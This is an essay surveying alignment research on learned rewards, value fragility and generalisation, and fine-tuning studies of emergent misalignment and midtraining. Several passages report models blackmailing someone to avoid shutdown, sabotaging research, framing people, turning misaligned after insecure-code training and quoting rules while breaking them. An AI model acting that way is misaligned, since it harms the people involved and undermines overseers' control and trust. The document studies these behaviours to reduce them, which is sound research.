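Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study how the expected error of a learned reward function relates to *regret*, which is how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the best possible. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But they also prove that no fixed level of expected error is low enough for every realistic distribution of data, so a reward function can have low expected error and still lead to high regret. They call this an *error-regret mismatch*.

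Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. To lose 0.9, a system must prefer a plan worth 0.9 less than the best one, so its errors in scoring those two plans must add up to at least 0.9. If every plan has at least one chance in 1,000 of coming up in the data, those errors add at least 0.0009 to the average error, so an average below that rules out a loss of 0.9. But if the bad plan comes up once in a million draws, the average error can be as low as 0.000001 while the loss stays the same. Developers who know how rare the rarest plan is can work out what average error would be safe. If they choose the target error first, some plan may be so rare that meeting the target doesn't rule out a large loss. A breach with the sixth feature never comes up in the old data, so even an average error of zero on those data doesn't limit the error on it.

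Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, which is a form of *regularisation*. With the penalty most common in RLHF, the ideal result is to multiply each plan's original probability by e^(k × score) and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The weaker the penalty, the larger k is. To see the effect, suppose that 1% of the plans are worth 0.9, that the bad plan makes up 0.1% as before, and that all the others are worth 0.5:

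| k | Chance of the bad plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.52 |
| 13 | 19% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 42% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.06 |

Moderate optimisation helps, but strong optimisation is disastrous. Yet the average score rises all the way down the table, so developers who watched only the score would see no reason to stop. The best amount of optimisation depends on where the errors are, which developers don't know. Fluri and colleagues show that problems like the original mismatch persist under the kinds of regularisation common in RLHF.

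### How many errors can a value survive?

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since at least 2009 about whether human value is *fragile*, meaning that optimising the world for a slightly wrong version of it would leave almost nothing of value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) states the question mathematically. It supposes that researchers can guarantee that a system's values are close to human values, in some exact sense, before they let it optimise the world.

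Each state of the world has a true value and a score from the system. An optimiser is any process that moves probability towards high-scoring states, so that as its power grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up near the top score. The scores are *catastrophic* if this drives the expected true value to its minimum, whichever optimiser the system uses and wherever it starts. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophes, in which the true value ends up no higher than some chosen level.

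Their simplest theorem covers a finite world, with values from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge rates all 64 kinds of broken promise, gives different ratings to some of them, and gives none of them a 1. One wrong score can then be catastrophic, because the system could give the worst kind a 1 and so rank it above all the others. A test that allows even one disagreement will therefore pass some catastrophic set of scores. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction with two switches. People rate the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision, and the system agrees about the first three but scores the collision at 1. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one such error among them would do the same harm.

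The result changes if some states are perfect. Suppose the judge thinks the assistant makes no difference and rates every right breach 1 and every wrong one 0, so that 16 of the 64 kinds are perfect. Guaranteeing disaster now takes at least 17 errors, because the system has to mark down all 16 right kinds and mark up a wrong one. If it only marked up one wrong kind to 1, that kind would tie with the 16 right ones, and the outcome would depend on how the system broke the tie. A standard that many options fully meet can therefore tolerate more errors than one that no option fully meets.

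A second theorem covers worlds that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The researchers now guarantee that the system's scores are rarely off by more than some small amount. Some catastrophic set of scores always meets this guarantee, however small the amount and however rare the exceptions. The proof adds a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state, with small adjustments elsewhere so that no other state scores as high. The spike can be thin enough for random testing to miss it almost every time.

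These spikes resemble the erratic preferences that the convergence theorem excluded by using a closed class, and a limit on how fast scores can change would restrict them too. Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes each state, and neither the true values nor the scores can change by more than 0.1 for each step of 0.01. A spike that lifts the worst state's score from 0 to 1 must then make the scores wrong by more than 0.1 over at least 4.5% of the range, so a test strict enough to forbid errors that large over that much of the range would rule out the spike. This protection weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With ten features and the same limit on how fast scores can change, the share of states with such errors can be as small as 0.045^10, or about three parts in a hundred trillion.

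In the third version, the system's objective includes everything people care about and differs from the true value only in the rate at which it trades one thing against another. Suppose the true value is 2a + b, the system maximises a + 2b, and resources limit the options to a² + b² ≤ 1, with neither amount negative. The system's choice then has 80% of the best possible true value. If the system gave almost all the weight to b, its choice would still have about 45%, and no exchange rate could do worse. Cross and colleagues prove that, for bounded sets of options, the lowest true value a wrong exchange rate can lead to is the lowest found among the options where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. In their restaurant example, where a system weighs the number of meals against the customers' satisfaction, one of these options is to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy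 nobody.

These theorems show that catastrophic scores exist, but not how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the spiked scores in their proof not particularly natural, and expect that most natural sets of scores would be well aligned if the test were strict. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each set of scores. A preference for simplicity can provide those probabilities only after we choose a language for describing the scores, as the "preventish" example showed.

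They also suggest systems that optimise less, such as the quantilisers in Demski's sketch. In the earlier example, a quantiliser that picked at random from the top 1% of plans would choose the bad plan 10% of the time and achieve an average true value of 0.81, well above the best value of 0.61 under the penalty. Errors stay limited because picking from the top 1% makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was before, so an average error of 0.001 can grow to at most 0.1. But the system gives up some of the benefit of searching harder, and the plans it starts from have to be reasonably safe.

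### Nothing to check values against

In a series of posts in 2026, Armstrong argued that AI systems need *value generalisation*, the ability to extend people's values correctly to situations new to both them and the system. He contrasts this with extending factual concepts. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, because observations supported the change. A system meant to prevent suffering cannot discard the concept of suffering just because it can predict the world using a description that leaves the concept out. It has to work out what counts as suffering in that description. In Armstrong's view, unlimited observation and computing power would settle the factual questions but leave the moral choices open.

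The contrast is slightly overstated, because a learner trying to predict the promise judge can check its predictions by asking her. That check fails when she has no settled view, she doesn't understand the case, or the system can influence her answer. All three become more likely as the cases become stranger.

Armstrong distinguishes three ways for a system to handle new cases. In *naive* generalisation, it applies its existing categories to them. A classifier that learned "wolf" from photographs with snow in them, for example, may call a husky a wolf because the background is light. In *guided* generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so the skill of generalising stays with them. In *explicit* generalisation, the system recognises that a case is new in a way that bears on its values, works out which features should decide it, reaches a decision and then criticises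 that decision. Armstrong wants the method to be explicit so that developers can build it into the system's goals, because a system may know what people would approve of and still pursue something else.

The first step would be useful by itself. A system that noticed none of its examples involved an assistant could stop and ask whether the promise binds, even if it didn't know the answer.

Armstrong also thinks alignment probably cannot be divided into simpler problems that avoid this one. He considers a proposal that a system should just follow the uncoerced judgement of a well-informed person. To inform her, the system must decide which details matter, including whether to mention the suffering of insects. Coercion is also hard to define. "Do this now or your child will die" puts a parent under extreme pressure, but she would want to hear it if it were true. She would not want the system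 to have let the danger develop in order to get her agreement. The system therefore needs many of her other values to judge whether she is being coerced in a new situation.

The same thing happens with off-switches. Researchers can design a system to be indifferent to whether people turn it off, so that it won't resist them. But such a system might melt the switch down to make a coin, or start something irreversible just before they press it. To respect the purpose of the switch, it would have to extend that purpose to situations nobody described. Armstrong, who has worked on several methods of this kind, accepts that they work to a degree but confine systems to very narrow tasks.

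Armstrong's examples make a good case that no short rule will hold in every possible future. They don't show that a partial method combined with human supervision would fail in the situations a given system will actually meet. The claim that most alignment failures are failures of value generalisation is not very informative, since almost any case of a system doing the wrong thing in a new situation would count as one. Armstrong acknowledges that his case rests on a judgement call that it makes sense to treat all these problems as one problem. He also expects the research to make AI systems more capable in general, and would prefer that to happen while they are still weak.

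### Do language models already have the skill?

Armstrong believes that people can generalise strongly in a way that current language models can't and probably never will. Commenters on his posts disagreed, and one argued that models absorb both people's values and their ways of extending them from an enormous amount of human writing, so they should cope with about as wide a range of situations as people do and become unsure where people would. The same commenter thought that people behave well partly because others are watching, so a model that resembled them would be less reliable when nobody was watching. Later training could also spoil what the model had learned.

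Another commenter granted that models generalise worse than people but thought most observers exaggerate the gap. He added that a system can learn to apply its skills in new situations without learning to apply its values there, and Armstrong agreed.

As an experiment, Armstrong asked a language model about a dispute over whether a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" was a human being, and the model said yes. He had in mind a plucked chicken, like the one Diogenes supposedly brought to Plato's Academy to mock the definition of man as a featherless biped. Armstrong took the answer as evidence that models don't question the description they are given. A commenter replied that anyone who saw the chicken would have far more information than those few words contain. That objection seems fair, and plenty of human readers would probably also have assumed the fellow was human.

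Armstrong replied more broadly that developers can fix almost any failure once someone has turned it into a test, but that new failures keep appearing outside the tests. He conceded that both sides can read the evidence as confirming their view. If every success counts as a patch, success on a test cannot refute him, so he would need to predict which situations outside its training a model will get wrong. Experiments on language models can at least compare how far particular values generalize beyond their training examples.

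### Does continued correction solve the problem?

If no fixed standard will fit every future case, the natural response is to keep correcting the standard. Spizzirri thinks this is the right direction but that present methods don't go far enough. He argues against static encodings of value on three grounds. The first is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The second is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can represent them. The third, which Spizzirri calls the *extended frame problem*, is that an AI system in wide use changes the world, and with it the meaning of the terms its developers used to write down the values.

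He gives the example of transparency. When developers train a system to be transparent, they may mean that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. The original examples don't show whether clarity or faithfulness mattered. A similar problem can arise with consent if users approve of something only because the system has cultivated their trust.

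Spizzirri thinks the usual remedies also interfere with one another. Collecting more judgements is a response to the first problem, but the extra judgements reflect conflicting values. Keeping those values separate, rather than forcing them onto one scale, assumes that their meanings stay fixed. He attributes the trouble to *closure*, which occurs when a standard stops responding to the process it governs. Regular retraining, in his words, "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Even a system that adjusts itself continuously is closed, in his sense, if its objective and concepts stay fixed. He wants systems whose values form through continuing interaction with people and can change in their basic concepts as well as their details.

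Continued correction is a better response to this argument than Spizzirri allows. The first two parts of the argument apply to every system, however open. Spizzirri admits that openness does not close the gap between "is" and "ought", and that an open system still has to choose when values conflict. Only the third part is a special problem for static standards, and correction is aimed at that problem. Retraining can also introduce new concepts. Once people notice the difference between clear and faithful explanations, they can ask raters to judge each separately. In the promise example, the sixth feature is a new concept of this kind, and adding it to the description is part of the correction.

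The number of corrections needed again depends on the learner's bias. A learner that memorised verdicts would need 32 more for the sixth feature, 64 for a seventh and 128 for an eighth. But suppose the learner already knows the judge's rule for promises made in person and considers only rules that are lists of conditions. The new feature then either makes no difference or always makes a breach wrong, and one verdict on a breach that would otherwise be right is enough to tell which. If the judge's real view is that promises with the new feature don't bind, no list of conditions can express it, and the learner will not get it right until somebody widens the class of rules it considers.

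Corrections also have to come in time, and someone has to notice that they are needed. A standard that stays fixed for a month is harmless if the worst the system can do in that time is give some bad advice, but not if the system can find the plan with the false score in a single search and carry it out. Spizzirri similarly thinks a closed standard is often adequate for tools but inadequate for autonomous systems. Raters who believe the staged rescue is real will never report an error, and daily retraining would only teach the system the same mistake more often.

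The open systems that Spizzirri prefers would face these difficulties too. Their values might drift, or people might manipulate them, and someone would have to tell healthy development from drift. He argues that people could watch for such problems as they do with children, but concedes that the rules for watching could themselves become a closed standard. He also says the strongest objection to his argument is that "open specification" is only a placeholder for a solution, and he grants that this objection has force. Until somebody builds an open system, the practical choice is how often to correct a closed standard.

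## What do language models learn from examples of good conduct?

How often a standard needs correcting depends partly on how well a model applies the examples it already has to new cases. Researchers first measured this with large collections of moral questions. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released one of these, ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday moral sense. The best models of the time did fairly well on ordinary test cases and much worse on a harder set.

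Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. On cases it had not seen, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Adding a few words to a case could reverse Delphi's judgement, often sensibly. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong.

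The unseen cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so the 92.8% doesn't show how well Delphi would judge different kinds of cases. A learner with the preventish rule would also match every new verdict about spoken promises. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi was biased and inconsistent.

Delphi only labelled situations, but language models now write code, send emails and carry out tasks, so whether a model acts on a moral judgement matters more than whether it can predict one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional scenario used as a test at the AI company Anthropic. A model working as an email agent learns that somebody is about to shut it down, and that this person is having an affair. Models that threatened to reveal the affair often wrote beforehand that this could be considered blackmail, so they did not need more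 judgements like Delphi's 1.7 million to recognise it.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model can learn much more from examples of conduct than the examples show. They *fine-tuned* well-behaved models, meaning that they trained them further on a small, specialised set of data. In this set, users asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security holes without disclosing them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download.

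One control group of models trained on secure code, and another trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither group showed the same effect. The secure-code result makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on code is enough by itself to cause the damage.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose on all six of its tests. The largest rise was 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception, compared with 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. The paper suggests that the model may treat undisclosed security holes as a form of deception.

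Other models become misaligned less consistently. The same paper covers open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, each trained from two random starting points, and counts misalignment as consistent only if it appeared both times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found consistent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, and another study in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. The effect is real, but it may not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models with better initial conduct deteriorated more, though this may be partly because a model that starts with a high score has further to fall.

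### Examples as signs of character

The training examples of insecure code fit more than one rule, including "put security holes in code, and otherwise behave well" and "harm the user and don't mention it". The examples don't determine which rule a model learns, so when a model generalises broadly, the reason must be its inductive bias.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two findings about that bias. In one study, researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that they interpreted as misaligned *personas*, or characters, and showed that these patterns predict and control the effect. In another, researchers found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad conduct ended up with a similar internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that the broad rule is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data better, meaning it receives a lower penalty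 during training.

The bias probably comes from *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. In that text, a person's conduct tends to be consistent. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is likely to lie about other things too, and there are probably few stories about saboteurs who are otherwise scrupulous. A generally malicious character is therefore more *accessible* to the model, in Ebtekar and colleagues' sense, than the narrow rule about code.

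Training can go wrong even when someone checking the examples one at a time would find nothing to correct. In December 2025 Betley and co-authors published a follow-up on what they called *weird generalisation*. They fine-tuned a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it began answering unrelated questions as if in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, they trained a model on harmless personal details that all fit Adolf Hitler, and it took on his persona more generally.

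The same bias can be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models behaved better on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used in training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them with adversarial prompts.

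Each example can teach a model more than the verdict on that case, which helps anyone who hopes to teach a value with a limited number of examples. But the developer does not choose which character the model infers. A model that sees many examples of an assistant keeping its promises may become more considerate of people who rely on it. It may also become rigid about rules, since considerate people and rigid people both keep their promises, and it may then refuse to break a lunch appointment to help an accident victim.

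### The same code for a different reason

In the educational control, the assistant still supplied insecure code, but the user gave an innocent reason for wanting it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* concludes from this contrast that intent, rather than content, is the thing to explain. The models in the educational group learned the narrow behaviour without most of the bad character. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they still wrote insecure code about as often as the other models.

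The explanation did not remove the problem completely. When the researchers told these models that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity, a small fraction of their answers to unrelated questions became misaligned, but the same sentence had no such effect on the original model. Studies also disagree about how much the explanation helps. One study of open models found that the educational group was still significantly more misaligned than models without the fine-tuning, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found no clear difference between the educational group and the insecure-code group.

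Training on good examples can leave some misalignment from earlier training in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained first on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct. After all 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but misaligned answers returned, at a low rate, when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

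The 10,000 good examples fit both "behave well" and "behave well unless this looks like the old coding exercises". The second rule has the same structure as grue, with a type of prompt in place of the date. Ordinary training produced this rule by accident, so rules like grue can arise outside philosophers' thought experiments.

### Showing the reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to reduce blackmail and similar misconduct in Anthropic's Claude models. They measured it with three fictional dilemmas, in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime.

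The researchers first generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant declined to do anything unethical, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced a second set of answers by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant declined in this set too, but it explained the ethical considerations more often. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

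The comparison is fairly clean because the assistant made the acceptable choice in both sets, though the extra instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as adding reasons.

The dilemmas in that experiment were close copies of the test. To see whether less similar examples would also work, the team wrote conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on three million *tokens* (fragments of words) of this advice reduced misconduct to around 1%, about as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas had. The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

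Most of that gain depended on a model revising its draft advice to match Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this revision, misconduct was 19%. The revision could have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation, so this result is weaker evidence that the reasons in particular made the difference.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate run, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

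Another of their results fits the idea that models learn characters. In the research-sabotage dilemma, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. It seems to have learned good conduct partly as something Claude does, and applied it less when playing another character.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, mostly with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work and warn that other companies may get different results.

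### The same examples with different explanations

Chloe Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Anthropic study, tested the effect of stated reasons more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They kept the examples fixed and changed only the explanation. In midtraining, an extra stage after pretraining, the model trained on documents about the reasons for a kind of behaviour. It then trained on examples of the behaviour.

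Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated one of their experiments on six models. One set of documents linked liking cream cheese to affordability, and another linked it to America. Every model could then train on the same examples of an assistant favouring cream cheese. If the explanation in the documents determined what the model learned from the examples, the first version should come to favour affordable things in general, and the second should become more pro-American.

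Reading about America might make a model more pro-American even if it never saw the cheese examples. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues calculated

(both) − (examples only) − (documents only) + (neither)

where each term is the model's score for the value after that training. Suppose its pro-American score is 0.30 with neither, 0.35 with the examples, 0.40 with the documents and 0.60 with both. The result is 0.15, which is the extra effect of having an explanation *for those examples*.

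Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model with the largest effect for affordability, about 0.20, showed no clear effect for America, and the model with the largest effect for America, 0.16, showed none for affordability. Each figure came from a single training run. In this experiment, explanations influenced what models learned from examples only about half the time.

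A more practical test from the original study replicated better. In the model Qwen2.5, the misconduct rate in agentic dilemmas was 48% after fine-tuning on examples of good conduct alone, and 5% when the documents were added first. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they got 48% and 3%. The documents helped the newer Qwen3 much less, reducing its rate from 14% to 11%.

They also designed a cleaner test in an invented world, where an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. One rule is to choose the cheapest crew, which maximises profit. The other is to follow a charter, which never mentions price and gives priority to the qualified crews with the least work that year. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on the same 8,192 examples,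 in which both rules always led to the same choice of crew.

The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the rules gave different answers. In a second version of the experiment, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the rule the documents had not described.

| Rule in the documents | Followed it when the examples fitted both rules | Followed it after 2% of the examples favoured the other |
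|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The middle column is the best evidence so far that a model can learn different values from the same examples when they come with different explanations. The promise judge's learner is in a similar position. Thousands of verdicts might fit both "right if the breach prevented serious harm" and "right if the promiser gained nothing". The learner could not tell from the verdicts which rule to adopt, but it could learn this from documents that explain why preventing harm excuses a breach.

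Baines and colleagues treat the last column as a sign that midtraining is fragile, since a few examples outweighed 190 million tokens of training on documents. That concern is fair, but the models' response was partly reasonable. After the change, profit fitted all 8,192 examples and the charter no longer did. The unchanged examples supported both rules equally, so only the 164 new ones were evidence of which was correct. A learner that required a perfect fit would have switched completely to profit.

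The result is more worrying if the 164 examples are mistakes. Raters who are too lenient with likeable promisers could easily misjudge 2% of cases, all in the same direction. Ideally, a model that had learned the reasons would recognise those verdicts as errors, but these models mostly did not.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Documents would be most useful if they could teach conduct that no example shows. Baines and colleagues described all seven of the charter's clauses that could decide a case in the documents, but demonstrated only five in the later examples. Models learned those five fully even without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

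Some of this gain came from examples too, because many of the documents contained worked cases. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, as models trained on examples of some rules, they became less likely to follow the rules that had no examples. All these experiments used simple, artificial settings, and most had only one run per condition. Baines and colleagues add that AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

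OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the effect of training on documents about AI behaviour, without any later training on examples of good conduct. It follows up *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which argues that early training text shapes a model's dispositions, and that later training may not fully overwrite them. OpenAI started with a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one version on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, a second on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks.

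On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions of the model ranked in the expected order. On most of the more realistic conversations, the version given documents about well-behaved AI and the version given documents about badly behaved AI behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version without documents. On one test, the version given documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one given documents about well-behaved AI. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly.

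These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, but the experiments differed. OpenAI's documents described fictional AI systems in particular scenarios, whereas many of Anthropic's described the character Claude itself was meant to have. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so there were no examples of good conduct for them to explain. The study is good evidence that training on stories about AI doesn't generalize very far by itself, but weaker evidence on whether reasons help a model learn from examples.

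OpenAI's researchers hypothesize that any discussion of misconduct, good or bad, may make the subject more salient to a model and so help it learn from later training. That would explain why the two sets of documents had such similar effects.

### Which values go together

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a model's internal activity which other values would change when it was trained on one. They took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained separate copies of four models on 49 of them, one value per copy, using two training methods. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, in scenarios where two values conflicted.

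They score transfer as the share of the possible improvement that occurred. Suppose a model acts fairly in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and training it on honesty raises this to 80%. That closes half of the gap between 60% and 100%, so honesty transfers to fairness with a score of 0.5. If fairness instead fell to 45%, the model would have lost a quarter of its original 60%, and the score would be −0.25.

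Researchers represented a value inside a language model by comparing the model's internal activity on responses that supported the value with its activity on responses that opposed it. The average difference is a list of numbers called a *persona vector*. If two values have vectors that point in similar directions, training the model on one value should help with the other.

Liu and colleagues ranked all pairs of values by this similarity and compared the ranking with the measured transfer. Their best methods based on internal activity achieved a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but transfer may not be. For example, honesty may transfer to fairness better than fairness does to honesty. Comparing written definitions of the values achieved a correlation of only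 0.05.

A correlation of 0.45 is helpful for choosing what to test, but too low to replace testing. The low figure for definitions doesn't show that models ignore written reasons. Liu and colleagues compared the definitions with a separate program that measures similarity between sentences, so the result doesn't measure what the trained model could learn from them. The same program did much better when they gave it examples of responses that supported and opposed each value. For predicting what a model will learn, a few cases seem more informative than the definition they illustrate.

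The vectors also showed similar relations between values in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This suggests that pretraining on similar text leads different models to group values in much the same way, but not that the grouping is correct. Liu and colleagues cite other research in which training models to be warmer also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Warmth and flattery may well appear in the same texts, but few people would want a model that couldn't separate them.

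### Knowing a value and acting on it

The dispatcher experiments show how much a model's choices can differ from the values it states. After the 164 conflicting examples, the models that had read about the charter rarely followed it, yet in conversation they showed about as much knowledge of its clauses as before and endorsed it about as much. A developer who only asked them about their values would have missed the change in their choices.

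Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another model. The charter documents increased its compliance by 34% compared with a control when it learned by imitating the ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when it learned by trial and error with rewards. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

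Written reasons also need interpreting, like any other rule, and a model may connect a reason with the wrong feature of the examples. Pretraining makes this less likely by giving the model much of the background that people share, but that may not be enough.

Good conduct on a test doesn't show which rule produced it either. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to its blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas, in situations very different from them. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas too, so the test could not distinguish the two models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

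Baines and colleagues had written both rules and knew on which voyages the two would give different results, so they could tell which rule their dispatchers had learned. Nobody has a list of the rival rules for a value such as honesty, so testers have to guess what a model might have learned before they can design a case that would reveal it.
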